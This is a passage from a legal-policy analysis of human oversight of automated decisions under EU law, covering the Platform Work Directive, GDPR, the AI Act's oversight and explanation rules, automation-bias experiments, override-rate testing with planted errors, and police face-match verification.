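Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires "a human being" to decide on a suspension but does not mention the training or protection that Article 10(2) provides for overseers. A platform could argue that an employee who only approves suspensions is not "charged with" oversight and falls outside Article 10(2). The better view is that Article 10(2) covers her whenever her work includes rejecting the software's recommendations, since the power to override is the main thing it gives an overseer. National legislators could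 clarify this in one sentence.

Even an employee whom Article 10(2) clearly protects may struggle to enforce that protection. If she rejects 40 suspensions in a month and her manager moves her to night shifts, she has probably suffered "adverse treatment". But the Article 23 rule that makes the platform prove its motive covers couriers and drivers, not the platform's own staff. Unless national law provides otherwise, she has to prove why she was moved.

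### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone furthest in explaining what these words require in practice. It consulted on draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The guidance concerns Article 22 GDPR and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. According to its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final text covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, which were also the draft's four chapters.

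PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the draft wanted to know whether it would bind them. The authority calls the final version practical help, although Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it in binding terms such as "requires" and "mandates". Ignoring it does not in itself break any rule, but an organisation that does so may later struggle to show the authority that its reviewers do more than routinely approve automated decisions.

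The draft doesn't specify a *time per case*, because a serious decision takes longer to review than a trivial one. It suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers to see how long a case takes, then looking at daily targets. If a courier's suspension takes twenty minutes to check properly, one person can check 24 in an eight-hour day without a break. A target of 60 a day leaves eight minutes for each.

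On *information*, the authority asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm uses. A fraud model may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is protected, or flag a huge sum that results from a misplaced comma. The order in which reviewers see information also matters, because a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of the screen can influence how they read everything below it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The draft therefore suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. In the courier's case, the employee would look at the location data and customers' messages before the recommendation.

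*Freedom to disagree* requires that reviewers have the formal power to overrule the system, know how to do it, and know that they won't suffer for it. One of the draft's examples is a manager who sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. The authority accepts that an organisation may still check the quality of reviewers' decisions.

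ICO's *Human review*, the UK regulator's audit toolkit, advises organisations to log what reviewers decided and considered, including when they challenged the system. The Dutch authority also suggests counting overrides, but warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm. A log can also encourage acceptance if employees must write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but nothing to accept it. Asking for a short reason either way would be fairer, and it fits the draft's advice to train reviewers to justify both choices.

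### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up numbers, and also received a small loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

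In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers gave 460 of them no AI, 474 the fair version and 477 the generic one. They told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

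The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed both versions equally. They took the advice in 55 per cent of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, while choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched it half the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned more by always following either version.

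The professionals went against the AI's advice almost half the time, but it still changed whom they chose. Those without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair version, and with the generic version they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own prejudices had the same influence with or without AI, so they passed on the software's discrimination and added some of their own.

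Nobody in the experiment lost a real job or loan, and the sums at stake were around €5. The professionals also could not talk to the applicants, which is the main advantage a human reviewer often has over software. A careful recruiter with time for interviews might do better. But few real employers tell their staff so plainly that a system may discriminate.

The result points to a gap in the table above, where no provision deals with the overseer's personal preferences. A well-trained banker with full authority to override can use that authority to favour compatriots. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, does include "fitting intentions" in its profile of a good operator in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Levitina would even have organisations consider reviewers' moral character, which seems hard to test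 in a job interview. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes showing reviewers how their own decisions break down by group. This looks more practical, at least where the organisation may lawfully hold the data.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Other experiments have found far more deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped considerably, but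 even the very experienced radiologists, who had full authority to disagree with the AI, misrated most of the cases in which its suggestion was wrong.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) deferred less often. They first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 out of 560). Since the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, the pathologists must have accepted a larger share of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting errors more serious.

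*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment covered only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, so it could not measure what people overlook when a system raises no alarm, for example when a supervisor of fraud software misses the cases it never flags.

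Both of these groups committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the radiologists did not. That may explain part of the difference, and it supports the Dutch suggestion that reviewers decide some cases first. It can't explain all of it, because the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw the advice while choosing and still often ignored it. The tasks also differ too much for a direct comparison.

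The effort required to correct a decision also seems to affect oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Even if a platform gives its staff full power to override decisions, they may rarely do so if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a form with six fields.

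Oversight can also make results fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters chose which of an AI's recommended candidates to contact. On the paper's measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the recommendations scored 0.813. Human selection therefore closed most, but not all, of the fairness gap between the AI's recommendations and the recruiters' own searches. The Joint Research Centre's result therefore does not hold for all recruiters.

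### Police, moderators and job centres

Field evidence is scarcer and usually less clear. The best figures on policing come from London, where the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before anyone approached the person. Officers thought 26 of the 42 matches credible. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom only eight were the person on the watchlist. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites this research as an example of automation bias.

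The officers improved on the software. It was right in 8 of 42 cases (19 per cent), while they were right in 8 of 22 stops (36 per cent). They also spared 16 people a stop. But nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong person, even though an officer had looked at each match and believed it. Prüm II will rely on the same kind of judgment, although its reviewers will compare images at a desk rather than in a moving crowd.

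On content moderation, the Dutch authority draws on Ben Wagner's 2019 work on people who check posts that an algorithm has flagged on a large social network. They had a few seconds for each post and earned very little. Wagner found it hard to call them decision makers, and thought they were employed partly to suggest human control where there was almost none. The evidence is older than the Digital Services Act, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much has changed since.

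Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile, but according to their handbook the system recorded every change. One adviser remembered the trainer, who had helped design the tool, warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely made corrections. They had the formal power to override the algorithm but lacked what is listed in the last column of the table.

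Sometimes an organisation uses real judgment only for one kind of outcome. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another with a click because the automated score was low, even though the rejected candidate has the strongest interest in a human decision. If asked to demonstrate the process, the manager would probably show only the careful review.

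For work more generally, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most systems for managing workers assist human managers rather than replace them, but that work often becomes more intense despite the oversight. A manager who approves each rota may not notice the pace rising from month to month, though a platform's two-yearly evaluation could reveal it.

### What an override rate can show

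Regulators and companies like override rates because they are easy to count, but a low rate is equally consistent with good software and a passive reviewer. A loan officer who follows a credit score 98 times in 100, for example, may be doing so because the score is reliable or because they don't question it.

Two delivery platforms can have override logs that look the same even if one reviewer misses far more errors than the other. Suppose each platform's software recommends 1,000 suspensions in a month and each reviewer rejects 20, an override rate of 2 per cent. If all the rejected recommendations were wrong, but the software made 22 wrong recommendations at the first platform and 200 at the second, the first wrongly suspends two couriers and the second 180.

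Planted errors can distinguish the two. Each platform mixes in 50 invented cases that it knows to be wrong, such as a courier whose "missing" parcels all have signed receipts, and ensures that no real account is affected.

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations rejected | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors rejected | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated number of wrong recommendations | 20 ÷ 0.9 = about 22 | 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 |
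| Estimated number of wrongful suspensions | about 2 | 180 |

These estimates assume that the reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and *a* the share of correct ones she rejects by mistake. The override rate *o* is then:

*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

The log supplies only *o*, and one number cannot settle three unknowns. Planted errors supply *d*, and planted cases in which the recommendation is plainly right supply *a*. The platform can then work out how often its software is wrong:

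*e* = (*o* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

If the second reviewer also rejects 1 per cent of correct recommendations, the estimate falls from 200 wrong recommendations to about 111. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. Catching 5 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 3 to 22 per cent, which would mean between roughly 90 and 600 wrong recommendations. Even this wide range is enough to show that the second platform has a problem and that the first probably doesn't.

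A high override rate does not prove good oversight either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected about 45 per cent of the advice, but this did not prevent the discrimination. Agreement rates can pose the same problem in research. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but that measure counts both undue deference and cases in which the AI was right.

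Both the Dutch and UK regulators recommend tests of this kind, which they call mystery shopping. The Dutch authority also suggests including people whom the software did not flag, so that reviewers can't assume something is wrong with everyone they see. The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots an absurd error may still miss a subtle one. Staff should also know that they are being tested and how the results will be used, or the platform's reviewers may become frightened, like those in the Polish job centres.

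Planting errors to test overseers works only where someone knows the right answer. It is possible to check whether a parcel has a signed receipt, but people often disagree about whether a video condemns or glorifies violence, or which of two applicants a fair employer would hire. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that when people disagree about what the unbiased result would be, it is hard to show that automation bias led an overseer away from it. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. That seems about right for much of hiring and moderation, but too pessimistic for cases with checkable facts, which include many suspensions for fraud.

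### Green's criticism and the replies to it

The best-known case against oversight rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In it, the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. In his view, a requirement that does not work does harm, because it reassures the public and lets a government adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to give up. It also shifts blame from those who chose the system to the official who signed off on its result.

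Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say.

Several later writers accepted the criticism and focused on evidence of whether oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* made a similar case. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked, but it also cited child welfare experts who had corrected wrong advice. Levitina called for continuous assessment of human control. By 2025 the EU's data protection supervisor,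 the EDPS, shared part of the criticism, writing that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

Green's argument now looks too sweeping as a claim about what people can do. London's officers and the recruiters both improved on their software, and air passenger units reject more than four out of five matches. Without those reviewers, many more innocent travellers would be referred to the police. The Joint Research Centre and the mammogram study support Green, but they mainly show that results vary with the task and the design, which is a reason to test each arrangement before trusting it.

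The argument about legitimacy has held up better. In the passenger data case, the Court of Justice allowed the mass processing of bookings partly because of the manual check, although the published figures cannot show how accurate the reviewers are. The check may well be good, but the Court relied on it before anyone had measured how good it was, which is close to what Green objected to.

Parts of his remedy need no new legislation. The Dutch draft advises organisations to test an algorithm together with its reviewers before using it, and to record the results in the data protection impact assessment. Article 8 of the Platform Work Directive makes such an assessment compulsory for automated management by treating it as high-risk processing. Platforms must also seek the workers' views and give the assessment to their representatives. A union could then ask how many planted errors the reviewers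 caught, although the Directive does not oblige the platform to have run the test.

A regulator can also demand the evidence afterwards. In formal advice of October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select cases for inspection without a specific law, if they first examine the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. It later questioned whether the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) met these conditions. According to the Belastingdienst's response, the authority was concerned that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it was. The authority asked for a plan to put this right by 1 December 2025.

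## What the AI Act requires and where it overlaps with the three laws

The Dutch tax administration had to defend its human checks when its software was already in use, whereas the AI Act regulates oversight from the design stage. The Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk AI systems, which are those that belong to one of the uses or products it lists. The provider, which develops such a system or places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system under its authority, must then assign people who are able to oversee it.

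### What providers and deployers must do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells fraud software to delivery platforms could design a screen that hides the software's recommendation until the platform's employee has opened the courier's location data. It could also instruct platforms to have a second employee check every recommended termination.

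The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

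Article 14 does not generally require anyone to examine individual cases, so an overseer could have all five abilities without ever opening a courier's file. Awareness of automation bias may also have little effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning that the system might discriminate did not visibly change the professionals' choices. A provider could give such a warning and claim to have met the second requirement, but it would still have to show that people can oversee the system *effectively*.

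A safe stop is also harder to define for software than for machinery. A robot arm that halts is usually safe. If a platform stops its fraud software, couriers keep working and some fraud goes unnoticed, but if it stops the software that assigns orders, couriers earn nothing.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive is similar, but it also expressly requires enough overseers and protects them from reprisals. Article 26 doesn't define "support", which could include enough time for each case. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must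 suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

A large platform that develops software for its own use is both provider and deployer. The division of duties between these roles matters more for a police force or a small delivery company that buys a finished product, because the buyer can train its staff but cannot easily redesign a screen that shows "potential fraudster" above everything else.

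### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, unless the system is listed there for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

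The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation. This seems right for solely automated decisions, but it is less convincing when a person takes the final decision with crucial help from software, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR right does not cover such decisions.

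Article 86 could help an applicant whom a delivery platform rejects after a manager has read an AI system's assessment. The Platform Work Directive offers little help because the applicant has no account to lose, and the manager's involvement may rule out the GDPR right. Article 86 could also help a self-employed taxi driver whom the Directive treats as a "business user" and therefore excludes from its own right to an explanation.

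*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 itself provides no review or correction, so the rejected applicant would need another legal ground, such as discrimination, to act on the explanation.

### When the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, including Articles 14 and 26. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

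If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, its operators, including deployers, come under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's bans apply regardless. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Private companies have no such deadline, so a platform that introduces fraud software in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. The Platform Work Directive has no comparable exemption.

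The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter. But the provision that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its bans. Someone rejected by a company in December 2026 will therefore struggle to rely on Article 86.

The amendments also weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. Article 26(2) still separately requires overseers to have the necessary training.

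### Guidance and technical standards

The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, among others, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. It has published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deal with whether a system is high-risk. The Commission states in their general part that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

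*European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the Commission missed its February deadline for these guidelines and that the delay played a key role in the rapid passage of the amendments. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. There appears to be no final version yet, so the Commission could still change the passages on human involvement.

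If a system follows a published harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they had produced one such standard by October 2026, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. A provider designing an oversight screen today therefore has no harmonised standard to follow. It can consult national guidance, such as the guide to Article 14 by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but following that guidance does not create the same presumption.

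### Which systems fall under both sets of rules

The three other laws cover automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Recital 12 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A platform that automatically deactivates every driver rated below 4.2 probably isn't using an AI system, but it still breaches the Platform Work Directive. The Court of Justice barred the passenger information units from using self-learning criteria, and a unit that relies on rules written by its analysts may also fall outside the AI Act.

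| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Human involvement under the other law |
|---|---|---|
| Daily burglary score | Yes, unless the Act bans it | Article 11 Law Enforcement Directive |
| Analysts' rules for flight bookings | Probably not an AI system | Manual check of every match |
| Software that removes videos | No | Article 20 Digital Services Act, after a complaint |
| AI that recommends blocking a courier | Yes | Article 10(5) Platform Work Directive |
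| Fixed rating threshold for drivers | Probably not an AI system | Article 10(5) Platform Work Directive |

Annex III lists law enforcement systems that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, work as lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during investigations. Remote biometric identification, which includes most face recognition on camera footage, appears separately. A listed use can still be unlawful. The Act would ban the burglary score, for example, if it predicted crime from profiling alone.

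For work, the list covers systems that make decisions on working terms, promotion or termination, or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. It also covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Foodinho's excellence score would qualify if an AI system produced it. Software that offers each order to the nearest courier may not qualify, although the Platform Work Directive covers both.

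Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Software that removes videos would therefore not be high-risk, although an AI system that measures how quickly a platform's moderators work would be. Recital 118 refers to the Digital Services Act for the risks of AI embedded in very large platforms. Those platforms must assess how their services, including their algorithms, contribute to systemic risks such as threats to freedom of expression, and reduce those risks. If they do so, the authorities should presume that they have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

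The 2026 amendments follow the same approach. They made the Commission responsible for supervising, under the AI Act, AI systems embedded in very large platforms. According to recital 32 of the amending regulation, the Commission should begin with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. These could reveal that a platform's software makes far more mistakes in Maltese than in English, but they do not provide a reviewer for the man whose video disappeared. He still has to use the complaint procedure.

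### The laws that the AI Act leaves intact

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place, including the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. So even if a police force's system complies with Article 14, the force still needs a law authorising it to let the system decide alone.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers. The provision remains in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It refers to "workers" and "employers", terms that fit employees better than self-employed couriers. Recital 9 partly addresses this by stating that the AI Act should not affect the Platform Work Directive. A country that wants to give self-employed couriers more than the Directive requires can also cite Article 26(3), which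 preserves deployers' other obligations under national law.

The amended AI Act could help overseers detect discrimination. It now allows deployers of high-risk systems, not just providers, to process sensitive data exceptionally and under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias. For example, a delivery platform might use riders' answers to a survey about religion to check whether its scores disadvantage a particular group. The Platform Work Directive still bans the platform from using software to infer riders' religion.

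### Why adding a person does not change high-risk status

A decision falls outside Article 22 GDPR if an employee is meaningfully involved in it, and outside Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive if an officer is. The system remains high-risk under the AI Act, however. The European Commission explains in its May 2026 draft that high-risk status depends on a system's purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

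| Rule | Software decides alone | A person is meaningfully involved |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Applies | Does not apply |
| Article 11 Law Enforcement Directive | Applies | Does not apply |
| Article 10(5) Platform Work Directive, for blocking an account | Breach | Complies if the person takes the decision |
| AI Act, for a listed use | High-risk rules apply | High-risk rules apply |

The text of the AI Act supports the Commission's interpretation even if the final guidelines change. Article 14 warns of automation bias in high-risk systems that provide "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". That warning would make no sense if a system ceased to be high-risk whenever a person took the decision.

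Human involvement can still indirectly affect whether a listed system is exempt under Article 6(3). A provider can use this exemption if the system doesn't pose a significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects deviations from earlier decisions or prepares an assessment. For example, if software sorts couriers' uploads into folders for driving licences and insurance certificates, and an employee then reads them, the employee's role helps to show that the software's task is procedural. If the software also marks some licences as suspicious, that judgment could influence the decision, and the exemption probably no longer applies.

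Under the draft, software that recommends a specific outcome in a case does more than prepare an assessment. The Commission would also treat several linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a provider could not obtain the exemption by splitting a fraud tool into harmless-looking parts. A system that profiles people can never qualify for it. This excludes most fraud and risk scores, because they evaluate a person's behaviour or reliability.

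A company can therefore avoid Article 22 GDPR by making its human involvement meaningful, but it must still meet the AI Act's duties on design, logs and competent overseers. Meeting them may help it prove that the involvement was meaningful.

### A face match on recorded footage

Suppose a camera in a jeweller's shop records a burglar's face. Police software compares the image with a database of convicted people and returns one man as the most likely match. The police put the software into service in 2028, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it in full.

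This is remote biometric identification because the software compares a person's face with a reference database and identifies him without his active involvement. If the police had arrested the man first and searched the same database with his custody photograph, the draft guidelines would not treat the identification as remote, and the special rules below would not apply.

The police do not need authorisation for the first search, because Article 26(10) exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. It requires authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. The Commission distinguishes between finding out who a suspect is and finding out where he is. If officers next run the man's face through recordings from nearby stations to trace his route, they must request authorisation from a court, or from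 an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They may start the search before making the request, but must make it within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

#### Two people must confirm the match

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the police may not act on the identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to Recital 73, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatically recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough.

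The text does not specify whether the second officer may see the first one's answer, but this could greatly affect the results. In the London trials, officers believed about half of the false matches, though they were judging live footage under time pressure. Let *q* be the share of false matches that each officer wrongly confirms, and *r* the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both confirm is:

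*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation between the officers' mistakes | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|
| 0: independent mistakes | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 1: identical mistakes | 50% |

A second officer who always agrees with the first adds nothing. Some correlation between their decisions is unavoidable, since both look at the same pictures of two similar men, but the provider can reduce it by hiding the first officer's answer until the second has decided. The word "separately" in the Act is a good reason to require this. A second check also loses more correct matches. If each officer independently rejects 10 per cent of them, requiring both to confirm loses 19 per cent.

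The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Since the police are among the main users of face recognition, broad national exemptions could remove much of the rule's effect. But exemptions must be based in law, so a police chief cannot waive the rule just because of a staff shortage.

It is less clear whether a law that requires only one reviewer, as Prüm II does for cross-border matches, "considers" a second disproportionate. The exception should probably apply only if a legislature has addressed whether a second reviewer would be disproportionate. Otherwise, any older law that mentions a single reviewer could remove the safeguard by accident. The rest of Article 14 still applies to exempt police forces, but it does not guarantee that someone checks every match.

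#### The police need more than the match

Article 26(10) also forbids the police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on the man "based solely on the output" of the system. The European Commission writes that this rule adds to the oversight required by Article 14. Officers could, for example, check whether he was somewhere else at the time.

If two officers agree that the faces match, they have met the two-person rule but probably still cannot arrest him, because they have confirmed the output without finding any other reason to suspect him. His conviction gives them almost no further reason, since everyone in the database has been convicted, but a phone record that places him near the shop that night would.

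The police could argue that the officers' judgment counts as something beyond the system's output. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive gives this argument some support, because its ban does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. But that ban concerns decisions based solely on automated *processing*, whereas Article 26(10) of the AI Act concerns decisions based solely on a system's *output*. If confirming the output were enough to satisfy Article 26(10), that rule would add very little wherever two people must already confirm the match.

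Article 5(3) contains the same bar for live face recognition in public places, and it has applied since February 2025. The conditions for live use are stricter. The police normally need authorisation before they start, though in an urgent case they may start without it if they request it within 24 hours. They may use live recognition only for certain aims, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Burglary is not a listed crime, so they could not search live cameras for the man merely because they suspect him of this burglary.

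#### The Law Enforcement Directive applies alongside

The Law Enforcement Directive still requires the police to show that using the man's biometric data is strictly necessary. Its ban on solely automated decisions is wider than Article 26(10) in one respect, because it also covers decisions that significantly affect someone without changing their legal position. If software placed the man under closer surveillance after the match, Article 26(10) might not apply, but the Directive probably would.

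In another respect, the AI Act is stricter. Unlike the Law Enforcement Directive, Article 26(10) has no exception for decisions that a law authorises, so a national law could not allow an arrest based only on a face match from recorded footage.

The man may not know that software identified him, because the AI Act leaves notice in police cases to the Law Enforcement Directive, which has exceptions for investigations. Once he finds out, he can ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, unless a lawful exception applies. The police must also document each use of the system in the case file, which gives his lawyer a specific record to request.

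If the police had put the software into service before 2 December 2027 and not significantly redesigned it, they could have until August 2030 to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Until then, the man would have to rely mainly on the Law Enforcement Directive and national criminal procedure, neither of which necessarily requires a second officer to look at the match.

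## How far the other laws can guide the reading of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it does not define that word, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted it yet. The other laws are more specific on several points, such as what a reviewer must check and how an employer must treat staff who overrule the software. The Court's case law supports using those laws to fill the gaps in Article 14, but only in some situations.

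### How the Court reads one law by another

The Court interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to, and sometimes by its drafting history. If more than one reading remains possible, the Court prefers one compatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It used this approach in the passenger data case to derive detailed rules on manual review from a short directive. But it cannot use the Charter to rewrite a clear provision.

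Other EU laws can be part of the context for interpreting a provision. In *Vapenik* (C-508/12, 2013), one private individual had sued another over a loan and wanted a certificate that would make the judgment enforceable across the EU. The regulation on these certificates gives consumers special protection. The Court looked at how EU laws on unfair contract terms, jurisdiction and applicable law treat consumers, and found that they protect a weaker party dealing with a business. It concluded that the regulation's special protection did not cover a contract between two private people.

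In *Pillar Securitisation* (C-694/17), decided in 2019, the Court refused to apply a limit from one legal instrument when interpreting another. A woman living in Iceland had borrowed more than €1 million from a bank in Luxembourg. Under the Lugano Convention, which extends the EU's rules on jurisdiction to Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, a creditor must normally sue a consumer where the consumer lives. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive does not cover loans above €75,000, so the Luxembourg court asked whether someone with a larger loan could still be a consumer under the Convention. The Court held that the ceiling was irrelevant because the two instruments had different aims, and the wish for consistency could not justify a reading unconnected with the Convention's own scheme and purpose.

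Both cases concerned the word "consumer". The Court applied the word's meaning in one law to another where both laws protected the same kind of person for the same reason, but refused to carry over a limit that served a different purpose. A phrase that appears in both the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive is therefore a reason to compare the two laws, but it need not mean the same in both.

Regulators can also apply two laws to the same system without giving their terms the same meaning. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to a consultation welcomed its view that the Digital Services Act and the GDPR have equal rank and need a coherent interpretation. The final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) treats the two laws' restrictions as cumulative. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted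 advertising, even where the GDPR would allow the processing. A recommender system that the Digital Services Act permits may still make a "decision" under Article 22 GDPR if its choice of content has serious consequences for someone.

### Product safety and individual rights

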